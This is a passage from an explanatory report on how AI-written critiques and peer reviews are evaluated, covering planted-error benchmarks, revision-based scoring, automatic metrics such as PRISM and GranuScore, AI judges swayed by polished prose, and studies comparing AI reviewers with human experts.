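where k is a number that they could adjust. Suppose that one critique objects to two passages and has a score of 3.0, while another objects to five and has a score of 2.2. If k is 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 3.2 to 2.7. If k is 0.5, the longer one wins by 4.7 to 4.0. A higher k therefore gives a more thorough critique with more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance was best for people who use critiques to evaluate AI output.

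When programmers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or change its comments, their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented problems and nitpicks. CriticGPT dates from 2024, but newer models also need to be tested both for the bugs they miss and for the invented or trivial problems they report.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Heng Li, a computational biologist, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but doubts that this is much evidence of how well it reviews papers. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) argues that the clinical-trial experiment has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences, where authors must answer every comment. Li considers a long review that misses the central scientific issues far worse than one that asks for too little.

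The objection is strongest against errors that contradict something else in the paper. A reviewer can find such an error by comparing two passages, as with the mismatched pupil numbers in C. To find B, the reviewer has to think of something the paper doesn't contain, test scores from before the trial, and see why the conclusion depends on them. Zubeldia and colleagues explicitly leave out missing controls, along with novelty and significance, because these rarely have an answer everyone would accept.

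Some researchers have tried to plant less obvious faults. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) includes errors that a reader can detect only by connecting several sections. Litvak's first set of errors proved too easy for the models, so the final set included information deleted from the papers. For example, Litvak removed one paper's explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measurement. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of the seven was a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. A careful reviewer would ask about this, because researchers who try many measures and report only the successful ones can make chance results look real.

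The clinical-trial studies answer part of Li's objection. The planted errors included biased assignment of patients to treatments, a design flaw that could easily decide a real review. B is the same kind of criticism, since nobody assigned pupils to the two schools at random. The models scored high on these papers, which suggests they can find at least the well-known flaws in a standard type of study. Weaknesses that depend on a field's particular theory or history are harder to plant and may also be harder to find.

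Another approach is to use errors that occurred naturally. Teo and colleagues tested their system on withdrawn papers and compared its reviews with the authors' explanations for withdrawing them. It identified the stated problem in 16 percent of cases, or 26 percent if a similar concern counted. Its result for contradictions in main claims was far higher, at more than 70 percent. The gap could have explanations besides realism. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and theoretical physics, but the researchers had designed the system for machine learning. Some of the authors' explanations were also too vague to match with confidence. One said only that a particular lemma, a small result used in a larger proof, had a flaw. The review had questioned the same lemma, but the stricter comparison counted this as a miss.

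Planted errors also aren't always easier to notice than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing the bugs their programmers inserted than a set of natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers. The natural bugs were easier because a person had already caught each of them once. A collection of known natural errors is therefore biased too, because it leaves out the ones nobody has found.

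Even if a benchmark's errors are realistic, its overall detection rate can mislead if the mix of errors differs from that in real papers. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of numerical mistakes and 30 percent of omissions. It would score 60 percent on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If omissions made up 80 percent of the errors in real papers and numerical mistakes the rest, it would catch only 42 percent of all the errors (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30). Litvak gave the categories of error equal weight because nobody knows how common each is in published research. Until someone finds out, a detection rate for each kind of error is more informative than a single total.

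### Scoring the revision

A critique can also be judged by whether it helps someone improve the work. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Earlier tests mostly scored a critic's verdict on whether an answer was right or wrong, but a critic can correctly say that an answer is wrong and give a useless or mistaken reason. Tang and colleagues had people examine critiques from one such test and found that 81.3 percent gave the correct verdict, but about a third of those were poor critiques.

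RealCritic works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question with a known answer and give the critic model another model's solution to it.
2. The critic writes a critique of that solution.
3. In the same response, the critic writes a corrected solution based on its critique.
4. The researchers compare the final answer in the corrected solution with the known answer.

The critic's score is the share of corrected solutions that reach the right answer. Tang and colleagues call this a closed loop, because a critique is scored by its effect. In another version of the test, a model criticises its own solution and can go through several rounds of criticism and correction. Of the models tested, which are now old, only OpenAI's o1-mini improved its own answers this way, and some of the others made theirs worse.

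The score can mislead because the model that makes the corrections may not need the critique. Take the program that averages test scores. One critic writes, "Handle unusual inputs more carefully." Another writes, "The program crashes when a class has no pupils, because it divides by zero." A strong programmer, human or AI, might find and fix the bug after reading either comment or neither. Both critics would then get full marks, although the first comment would fit almost any program.

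Tang and colleagues recognised that a model could ignore the original solution and solve the question afresh. They adjusted their instructions to discourage this and checked the responses for it. But a model can appear to follow a critique while relying on its own ability, so it also helps to measure what it can do alone. The same reviser should get the same faulty work, the same instructions to correct it and the same amount of time, but no critique. The value of a critique is then

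gain = share correct after revision with the critique − share correct after revision without it.

Suppose that a reviser starts with 100 faulty programs and gets these results:

| What the reviser receives | Programs correct after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 80 | n/a |
| Vague critiques | 82 | 2 points |
| Specific critiques | 95 | 15 points |

The vague critiques contributed almost nothing, although they seem excellent judging only by the 82 correct programs. Even their small gain might come from telling the reviser that something was wrong. A second control, in which the reviser learns only that the program has a fault, would separate the effect of that hint from the effect of the critique's content.

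The choice of reviser still matters, because a very strong one gains little from any critique and a very weak one may fail to carry out good advice. The test should also include some work that is already correct, since a false criticism can persuade a reviser to introduce errors. Developers need the same safeguards when they train critics on the revisions that result from their critiques. Otherwise, they may reward critics for the reviser's skill.

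Research papers are harder to score than programs, since they have no answer key and some of their flaws can't be fixed by rewriting. The tutoring-app researchers could correct the 31st pupil in C within a minute, but they couldn't respond to B by adding test scores from before the trial, because nobody had collected any. Their best revision would withdraw the claim that the app caused the 8-point difference, which would make the paper more accurate but less impressive. A judge who preferred papers with strong findings would give B a lower score than C.

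## Can software tell a generic criticism from a specific one?

Expert grading is too slow to repeat for every new model, and scoring revisions works best where an answer key exists. Researchers have therefore written software that scores reviews automatically. The simplest programs count words and phrases. Others compare a review with human reviews of the same paper, or have a language model grade it. A useful program should at least score criticism B (the two schools may have differed before the trial) above criticism A ("More experiments and baselines would strengthen the paper"). Many can, but a review with little substance can still score well on any of them.

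### Counting phrases and references

Besides surveying reviewing policies, Fichtl and colleagues applied several automatic measures to one set of reviews. They had GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers that *Nature Communications* later published. They used the versions that the human reviewers had seen, because a revised paper may no longer have the problems those reviewers raised. Their main averages were:

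| | GPT-5 | Llama | Qwen | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per review, ICLR | 3,447 | 1,893 | 2,579 | 454 |
| Words per review, *Nature Communications* | 1,306 | 992 | 913 | 550 |
| Granularity, ICLR (lower is finer) | 60.7 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| Granularity, *Nature Communications* | 61.5 | 73.0 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Weaknesses with a recommended action | 100% | 98% | 97% | 69% |
| AI judge's overall score, ICLR (1 to 7) | 6.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
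| AI judge's overall score, *Nature Communications* | 6.3 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |

The researchers searched the ICLR reviews for stock phrases that would suit almost any machine-learning paper, such as requests for "real-world datasets" or for an analysis of "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much the results depend on settings chosen before training). Each phrase appeared in Llama's reviews of 9 to 37 of the 50 papers, Qwen's reviews of 2 to 24, and GPT-5's reviews of 0 to 8. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews.

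This is a simple version of the substitution test, but it only catches phrases on the list, and a reviewer can easily reword them. It can also flag a good criticism. For example, if a paper claims that its method works without any tuning, a reviewer may be right to ask about hyperparameter sensitivity.

Software can also count how often a review points to a numbered figure, table, section or equation. GPT-5 did this 113 times per ICLR review, Qwen 28 times, human reviewers 1.3 times and Llama less than once. GPT-5's reviews were also much longer, but even per word it made about 11 times as many references as the human reviewers. The models were instructed to cite such evidence, so the count partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

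A criticism can cite a specific part of a paper and still be unimportant. Criticism C cites Table 2 but is a nitpick about one pupil. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that AI reviews draw heavily on papers' appendices for the weaknesses they list. Authors usually put supplementary details there, so these weaknesses may have little to do with a paper's main claims.

Fichtl and colleagues also used GranuScore, which rates how fine-grained a text's statements are. It rated GPT-5's reviews as more fine-grained than the human ones at both venues. That seems to contradict the researchers' summary, which lists generic criticism among the weaknesses of AI reviews.

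Looking at each model separately resolves most of the contradiction. Llama wrote most of the stock criticisms, and its reviews were also the least fine-grained. GPT-5 wrote far fewer stock criticisms, but its most frequent stock phrase still appeared in 16 percent of its reviews, compared with at most 7 percent for any phrase in the human reviews.

A criticism can also be detailed without being specific to the paper. "Report the standard deviation of the test scores separately for boys and girls" is a detailed request, but it would fit nearly any study of schoolchildren. GranuScore measures how detailed the language is, so it can't show whether a criticism is specific to the paper.

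### Recommended actions are cheap

The table also shows that every weakness in GPT-5's reviews came with a recommended action, while human reviewers recommended one for only 69 percent of theirs. Authors want to know what to change, so the models are more helpful than people by this measure, but a recommendation can still be generic. Llama reached 98 percent with reviews that were full of stock phrases and rarely pointed to anything in the paper. One of its typical criticisms was that the paper could benefit from a more comprehensive analysis of hyperparameter sensitivity. This recommends an action, as Criticism A does, but doesn't explain why the paper needs it.

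The prompts asked the models for "constructive and actionable insights", and a model can add a recommendation to any complaint in a few words. A human reviewer may leave out the recommendation because the fix is obvious, as with the mismatched pupil numbers in C, or because there is no fix, as with the missing scores in B.

Recommendations also differ in how much work they create for the author. New experiments or analyses made up 61 percent of GPT-5's recommendations, compared with 36 percent of those from human reviewers, who more often wanted a clearer explanation or a rewritten passage. An author may need an afternoon to explain something better and several months to run another experiment. A measure that only checks whether a recommendation is present scores both the same, even if the experiment would be pointless.

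### Scoring the support for a claim

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to measure whether reviewers support their judgements. They applied a set of automatic scores to human reviews and five AI reviewing systems on 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. One of these scores, Depth of Analysis, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the review into short statements and labels each one a claim or a premise. A premise is a statement that supports a claim.
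2. The model gives each premise a grounding score: 0 if it is vague, 1 if it refers to something in the manuscript, and 2 if it refers to something specific outside it, such as an earlier paper.
3. A program calculates R, the share of statements that are premises, and S, the premises' total grounding score divided by the highest total they could have reached.
4. It combines the two as Depth = 2RS / (R + S).

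This last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either R or S is low. Suppose a review has 10 statements, of which 4 are premises with grounding scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Then R = 4/10 = 0.4 and S = 4/8 = 0.5, so the review's depth is (2 × 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.9, or 0.44.

The score separates A from B. Criticism A is a claim without a premise, so its depth is 0. Criticism B has one claim and one premise, that section 3 gives no earlier scores. R and S are therefore both 0.5, which gives a depth of 0.5. The human reviews in the study had an average depth of 0.49.

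An empty criticism that scores higher than B is just as easy to construct, such as "More baselines would strengthen the paper, because Khan Academy is also widely used." The premise names something specific outside the manuscript, and under the instructions for the grounding score, naming a well-known model is enough for a 2. R is 0.5 and S is 1, for a depth of 0.67. The false accusation that the two schools sat different exams, with its three quotations from the paper, would get 0.6. Neither R nor S depends on whether a premise is true or supports the claim.

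Simply describing the paper can also raise the score. In one example Phan and colleagues discuss, a reviewer listed the paper's techniques, and the model counted the items as premises grounded in the manuscript.

The scores also depend on which model labels the statements and on its instructions. Human reviews had the highest average depth when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite or Claude Haiku 5.5 did the labelling, and the second highest when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Removing the examples from the instructions raised the average for every kind of reviewer by between 0.05 and 0.17. On a sample of 30 papers, even repeating the procedure with identical instructions produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first, although the reviewers that changed places had been nearly tied. Phan and colleagues therefore treat their depth rankings with caution.

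PRISM scores specificity separately, from 0 to 2 for each comment. The AI system CycleReviewer did best with 1.89, ahead of human reviewers with 1.73. But it averaged only about 0.3 out of 2 for justifying its comments. PRISM also uses a language model to check each alleged flaw against the manuscript. The model rejected about 16 percent of the flaws CycleReviewer alleged as invented, mistaken or unreasonable, compared with under 4 percent for a system called Reviewer2.

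Both rejection rates are probably too low, because the checking model tended not to reject flaws, especially generic ones like A, which are hard to dispute.

### Comparing a review with other reviews

Many older measures score a review by its similarity to human reviews of the same paper. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERTScore fell by only about 2 points out of 100 when other researchers compared reviews with human reviews of the wrong paper. The score mostly reflected what reviews of machine-learning papers have in common.

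Comparing individual criticisms is more informative. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5.5 extract each weakness from a review and compare it with the weaknesses human reviewers had raised. Two criticisms matched only if they made the same specific point about the paper. At ICLR, GPT-5's reviews covered 52 percent of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, while one human review covered 27 percent of those the other reviewers raised. At *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33 and 14 percent.

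GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers, so it had many more chances to match. The researchers therefore also calculated a length-adjusted coverage. For each paper, they took the average number of weaknesses per human reviewer, then calculated the AI review's average coverage across every possible selection of that many of its own weaknesses.

Suppose an AI review raises 24 weaknesses, 12 of which match different items on a list of 24 weaknesses raised by humans. Its raw coverage is 50 percent. If human reviewers raise 8 weaknesses each, the program takes selections of 8 from the AI review. These contain 4 matches on average, so the adjusted coverage is 4/24, or 17 percent.

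After this adjustment, GPT-5 was about level with the human reviewers, and Llama and Qwen were not far behind. The adjustment is fair to the human reviewers but may slightly underrate the models, because it is as likely to select a model's thirtieth objection as its main one. A model asked for only its eight most important criticisms might do better than it does with a random eight. GPT-5 covered 46 percent of the criticisms that GPT-5.5 classed as essential and 12 percent of those it classed as minor.

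A generic criticism can still count toward coverage if a human reviewer made the same complaint. Vague praise is a bigger problem. One broad compliment from Llama matched six human comments about a paper's strengths, which is partly why the researchers counted only weaknesses.

A cheaper matching method compares sentences by a numerical representation of their meaning. It produced almost the same average coverage as GPT-5.5, 36 percent compared with 37, but the two methods often matched different pairs of criticisms. An accurate average therefore doesn't guarantee that a program can recognise when two particular criticisms make the same point.

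Coverage gives no credit for a correct criticism that every human reviewer missed. To address this, PRISM pools the flaws raised by any human or AI reviewer and removes those that fail the check against the manuscript. It then measures how many of the remaining flaws each reviewer found. Reviewer2 found 64 percent of the critical flaws, compared with 31 percent for human reviews. But a system that raises many flaws also contributes many of the flaws used to score it. Since the checking model rarely rejects generic flaws, a long list of vague but defensible complaints could score well on this measure too.

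In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) used software to compare what reviewers focus on. The software labels every strength and weakness with a target, such as the method or the experiments, and an aspect, such as validity, novelty or clarity. They compared reviews by eight models, all now old, with the points that area chairs' meta-reviews gave as decisive for nearly 700 rejected ICLR papers.

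The labels are good at showing what the models overlook. The models often praised papers for novelty but rarely criticised them for lacking it, while human experts did both. But the labels are much too broad to identify generic criticism. Both A and B could be labelled as doubts about an experiment's validity, so a review containing only A would match one containing only B.

Shin and colleagues scored agreement between models and experts from 0 to 1 using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.37 overall, but 0.85 on whether it criticised the experiments when the experts did. The researchers take this as a sign that models are good at spotting problems with experiments. But a program that criticised the experiments in every paper might score about as well, because rejected papers so often have such problems.

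### Does the review change with the paper?

A reviewer who writes generic criticism will write much the same review of any paper. Shin and colleagues noticed this pattern in the models they studied. Each model raised nearly the same number of points on every paper, while the number that human experts raised varied a good deal.

*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in the content of reviews. The study used 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS whose reviewers had largely agreed, and grouped them by score as good, borderline or weak. Software then extracted the scientific entities in each review, such as tasks, methods, materials and metrics, and the relations between them.

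Human reviewers for ICLR 2025 mentioned an average of 9.12 entities when describing the weaknesses of good papers and 13.68 for weak papers, an increase of 50 percent. In GPT-4o's reviews, the average rose only from 3.70 to 3.91. The number of entities in GPT-4o's praise also barely changed, while human reviewers mentioned far fewer entities when they praised weak papers than when they praised good ones.

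Some of the increase in the human reviews comes from Li and colleagues sorting the papers by the reviewers' own scores, since a reviewer who gives a low score will write more to justify it. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4o's criticism stayed nearly the same. GPT-4o is also an old model. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 rated accepted ICLR papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, while Llama and Qwen rated both groups almost the same. Human reviewers, whose ratings influenced the decisions, separated the groups by 1.53 points.

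Counting entities is a poor way to judge any single review, because a reviewer could raise the count by listing ten popular datasets that the authors should have tried. Li and colleagues also checked whether each entity appeared in the paper. Human reviewers' criticisms contained about 69 entities that were absent from the paper for every 100 that were present, a higher ratio than in their summaries or praise. An absent entity can still be relevant, because a criticism often concerns something the authors left out. Criticism B, for example, is about test scores that appear nowhere in the tutoring-app paper.

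PRISM also compares reviews of accepted and rejected papers. Human reviews found a larger share of a paper's critical flaws when the paper had been rejected than when it had been accepted, by 4.9 percentage points. None of the five AI systems showed a statistically significant difference, but this does not establish Phan and colleagues' conclusion that the systems apply a largely uniform standard regardless of merit. Reviewer2's gap was 5.8 points, slightly larger than the gap for human reviews, but its results varied so much from paper to paper that the gap could be due to chance.

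### Measuring what a review adds

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, proposed a measure that penalises generic criticism more directly. It is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. They reasoned that an informative review of a paper should help to predict what a different reviewer will write about the same paper.

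A language model first rewrites both reviews in a uniform style, so that tone and format don't help. Another language model then estimates the probability of the second review twice, once after reading only the paper's abstract and once after reading the first review as well. The score is

log P(second review | abstract and first review) − log P(second review | abstract).

Suppose the second reviewer of the tutoring-app paper complains that nobody tested the pupils before the trial. Given only the abstract, the model might assign this complaint a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the first review contains B, the probability might rise to 1 in 100, for a score of log 10, or about 2.3. If the first review contains only A, the probability would hardly change and the score would be close to 0, because the model already assigns a high probability to reviewers asking for more experiments.

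Xu and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3 Sonnet write reviews from only the abstracts of ICLR papers. Such reviews can contain little beyond paraphrase and guesswork. They scored 0.57 standard deviations lower than human reviews. The gap shrank to 0.19 when the calculation left out the abstract, because a review then gets credit for merely showing what the paper is about.

A reviewer can still score well by repeating limitations that the authors admit. Several large models initially beat the average human review, but human reviews scored highest once the researchers also gave the predicting model a summary of the strengths and weaknesses stated in the paper. Repeated limitations tell the authors nothing new, but they are easy to mistake for substance because they are specific to the paper and usually correct.

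The main drawback is that the score depends on other reviewers. If B is the most important criticism of a paper but no other reviewer thought of it, it may get almost no credit. The method also needs human reviews to predict. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the other reviews, GPT-4o could unfairly be ranked the best reviewer. This is a practical concern because many human reviewers now use AI.

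### AI judges and polished prose

An AI judge can read both the paper and the review, so in principle it could apply the full three-step test. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 grade reviews of ICLR papers on a seven-point scale, where the lowest grade means a generic review that would fit any paper. GPT-5's own reviews averaged 6.7 and the human reviews averaged 3.5.

GPT-5 may have favoured its own writing, as the researchers acknowledge. It didn't favour all AI text, since it scored Llama's reviews no higher than the human ones at ICLR and well below them at *Nature Communications*. But it gave GPT-5's reviews essentially perfect marks for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness on paper after paper, so those marks can't be used to tell its good reviews from its bad ones. At equal length, GPT-5's reviews covered about as many of the human reviewers' criticisms as another human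 review did, so a lead of more than 3 points looks too large.

Earlier judges were easier to fool. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the reviews written from abstracts alone, it scored them 0.72 standard deviations higher than the human reviews. It also scored reviews slightly higher after the researchers added meaningless sentences, much as human raters did in the padding trial at NeurIPS. Yet in another test, on about 180 student reviews, GPT-4o's scores correlated better with an instructor's grades (0.54) than the mutual-information scores did (0.48). A judge can therefore grade ordinary reviews well and still overrate ones that are fluent but empty.

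*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tests more directly whether AI judges can separate the quality of an evaluation from the quality of its prose. The study uses 674 human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers and 4,044 AI rewrites of them, about six per review. The rewrites change the wording and style but keep the reviewer's judgements, arguments and recommendations. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 measures from four earlier studies, all meant to capture content.

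Three graduate students compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals and rated how faithful they were. Their average ratings were 4.28, 4.96 and 4.28 out of 5, and in 94 percent of their judgements the two versions were equivalent as feedback to an author.

The rewrites got significantly different scores from the originals on 23 of the 29 measures. Only seven measures were robust, meaning the average change was provably small. One of these seven is also among the 23, because its scores changed detectably but by a negligible amount. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge instead, 24 of the 29 measures kept the same classification.

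Rewriting raised the average for comprehensiveness by 0.38 on a five-point scale and the overall score by 5.6 points out of 100 on one set of measures. Better prose may make a review clearer, but it doesn't make it more comprehensive if the points stay the same. The rewrites scored lower on another set of measures, which compares each review with one written by a person, by as much as 1.2 points on a ten-point scale for analytical depth.

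The figure of 23 overstates the problem somewhat, because with 4,044 pairs even a tiny change is statistically significant. The robust measures are also less dependable than their name suggests. Most of them count or look for concrete things, such as criticisms, comments on methods or recommended actions. One counts the insights in a review, and rewriting changed this count by only about 0.4 on average, but the changes in individual reviews had a standard deviation of 5.3. Two versions of the same review could easily differ by five insights, although some of that difference may come from the judge's output varying between runs. Such a measure may be good enough to compare two large groups of reviews, but not to grade one reviewer.

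Robustness does not show that a measure can detect generic criticism either. A judge should also lower its score when a review loses content. Xu and colleagues tested this by deleting every other sentence from human reviews, and GPT-4o's scores fell by 1.29 standard deviations. When GPT-4o first filled the gaps with plausible text in the same style, its scores fell by only 0.42, even though the reviewers' original points were still missing.

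## How do AI reviews compare with human reviews?

The best AI systems now often produce substantive criticism. In the most detailed comparison with human reviewers, scientists judged 60 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. Results of other comparisons range from AI winning almost every time to a clear preference for human reviews. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the models, the kinds of human review and the judges.

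### Expert grades for single criticisms

The 60 percent figure comes from the *Nature* study by Kim and colleagues, in which scientists applied the three-step test to individual review items. The study covered 82 papers from the physical, biological and health sciences, 73 of which had appeared in *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the researchers collected up to three of the journal's first-round reports and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same early version of the manuscript.

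The models worked as agents, so they could open files, run programs and search the web. They had the papers' supplementary material and, for about three-quarters of the papers, the authors' code. The researchers blocked the publisher's websites so that the models could not look up the final paper or its reviews.

After grading the items, the scientists chose the best and worst human review of each paper. These are the average results per paper:

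| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct items (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Roughly 70 percent of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms passed the other two steps (60.0 / 86.2), compared with 52 percent of the top-rated humans' (48.2 / 92.3). Overall, GPT-5.2 led the top-rated humans by 11.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 3.0 to 20.3). Claude and Gemini had smaller leads that could easily be due to chance, but all three models were clearly ahead of the lowest-rated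 humans.

Kim and colleagues applied their five-item limit only to the AI reviewers and regard it as a stricter test for them. The limit may also have helped the AI reviewers, because a reviewer with room for only five criticisms will leave out typos and other small points. If a human reviewer adds ten useful corrections to five major criticisms, the share of items that pass all three steps falls, but the review is no worse.

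If items graded by two scientists count twice, the top-rated human reviewers had 544 items that passed all three steps, or about 5 per review, and GPT-5.2 had 259, or about 2.4 per review. The lowest-rated humans had about 2.2 per review, but an author had to read nearly twice as many items to find them as in GPT-5.2's reviews.

This probably explains why the scientists were less impressed by GPT-5.2 when they judged whole reviews. They rated its review as good as or better than the top-rated human's 48.6 percent of the time, and the lowest-rated human's 73.4 percent of the time. Claude's and Gemini's reviews matched or beat the top-rated human's only about 30 percent of the time.

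Longer AI reviews can be as good as short ones, but some contain a lot of filler. Kim and colleagues later built PeerReview Bench, a benchmark in which an AI model does the grading. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from 5 items to 15, it wrote 7.4 items per paper instead of 3.6, and about 95 percent still passed. A separate system called OpenAIReview, using Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 18.6 items per paper, but only 58 percent passed, compared with 71 percent for the same model under the five-item limit in Kim and colleagues' own system.

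The benchmark's percentages are probably too high. Its AI grader passed 89 percent of GPT-5.2's items, while the scientists had passed 60 percent. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures were close, at 53 and 50 percent. When Kim and colleagues tested AI graders against the scientists, the models matched a scientist's grades about as often as a second scientist did. But the scientists often disagreed about significance, so a grader could match them that often and still give marks that are too high.

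### What each side missed

About 26 percent of the AI reviewers' items (confidence interval 16 to 35 percent) did not appear in any human review of the same paper. The scientists passed 48 percent of these items on all three steps, compared with 55 percent of the items that a human reviewer had also raised. About one AI item in eight was therefore both substantive and new (0.26 × 0.48). At four items per review, that is about one such item for every two AI reviews.

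The AI reviewers also missed many of the human reviewers' substantive criticisms. A single AI reviewer raised 36 percent of them, and the three together raised 59 percent. Both figures are higher than for human criticisms in general.

The scientists could probably recognise the AI reviewers' items by their uniform layout, and may have graded them more harshly or more kindly as a result. All the papers were later published in *Nature* or a sister journal, so the study doesn't show how well the models review poor work.

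### Recurring weaknesses and strengths

The scientists' written comments help explain the grades. Kim and colleagues found 392 comments that described a specific weakness or strength of the AI reviewers. Of these, 260 concerned weaknesses, most often the following:

- not knowing what is normal in the field (54 comments);
- making demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46);
- reporting something as missing when the paper contained it (37);
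- repeating what another AI reviewer had said (28);
- writing vague or wordy criticism without a clear recommendation (24).

GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper's unpublished analysis details belongs to the first group, and Claude's false claim that the air-pollution paper ignored a known bias belongs to the third. Kim and colleagues attribute mistakes like Claude's to how much an agent has to read. The average manuscript had nearly 9,000 words, and many came with long supplements and dozens of code files. When an agent runs out of room for this text, it replaces some of the text with a summary, which can omit an equation the agent later reports as missing.

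According to Kim and colleagues, most of the items the scientists marked as incorrect came from unfamiliarity with the field's methods, lost details or an exaggerated view of minor issues. Only the lost details are plainly errors of fact, so the AI reviewers' lower correctness scores partly reflect disputes about what a field should expect of its authors.

The AI reviewers were mostly strong at work that people find tedious. Experts praised them for checking statistics and methods (45 comments), reading the submitted code (28), knowing technical details of the field (27) and noticing contradictions between sections (15).

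In one case, GPT-5.2 found an inconsistency in a paper that used a neural network to describe the electrons in a solid. The formula in the main text had two separate parts, one for each direction of electron spin, but the written algorithm multiplied two identical parts. The code could do the calculation in more than one way, so a reader could not tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had found the problem. The expert was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

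The third strength and the most common weakness can both be true, because a reviewer can know a field's technical vocabulary without knowing its customs. Published papers explain what a method does far more often than they explain which of its flaws the field tolerates.

### The AAAI-26 survey

At the AAAI-26 conference, authors and reviewers rated AI reviews of real submissions. Biswas and colleagues, who built the conference's multi-stage reviewing system, collected 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

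AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria that applied to both kinds of review. The largest advantages were for:

- identifying technical errors (0.67 points);
- raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61);
- suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54);
- suggesting improvements to the research design (0.49);
- overall thoroughness (0.48).

But respondents also thought that AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). All nine differences were statistically significant. The pattern resembles that in the *Nature* study, where AI reviewers also found more problems and made more mistakes. The high grades for significance in that study do not necessarily conflict with the complaint about minor issues, because its AI reviewers had to choose five items, while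 the AAAI reviews were often longer than readers wanted.

Among reviewers and chairs, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found a concern a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey has three problems as a comparison. People chose whether to answer, everyone knew which reviews came from AI, and the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. This imbalance can't explain all of the preference for AI reviews, because reviewers and chairs also preferred them, though less strongly.

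Third, the AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, so an author whose paper received a low score had a reason to resent the human reviewer but not the AI. At NeurIPS, authors had rated reviews that favoured their paper far above equally good ones that did not. The same tendency probably made the human reviews at AAAI look worse, which would also explain why the preference for AI was strongest among authors. But authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough, so resentment at rejection is not the whole explanation.

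### Claude against paid experts

Ordinary reviewers are often rushed and unpaid. King and Worthington wanted to compare AI with human reviewers at their best, so they used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts. It asks them to read the whole paper, be comprehensive and help the author revise, without judging whether the paper suits a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

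The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI reviewer and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5 then compared the AI review with the human one, both overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, framing and sources. Because AI judges can be swayed by which text they read first, GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

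King and Worthington found that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, both overall and in each area. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten of the pairs without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they preferred the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements. If these judgements were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 70 to 95 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only ten pairs, but the result would be very surprising if editors had no preference.

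King and Worthington also tested several ways in which the comparison might have misled them:

- **Length:** The AI reviews kept their advantage among pairs of similar length.
- **Style:** They also kept it after an AI model had rewritten the human reviews in the style of an AI review.
- **False claims:** The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews, and cited no invented sources.
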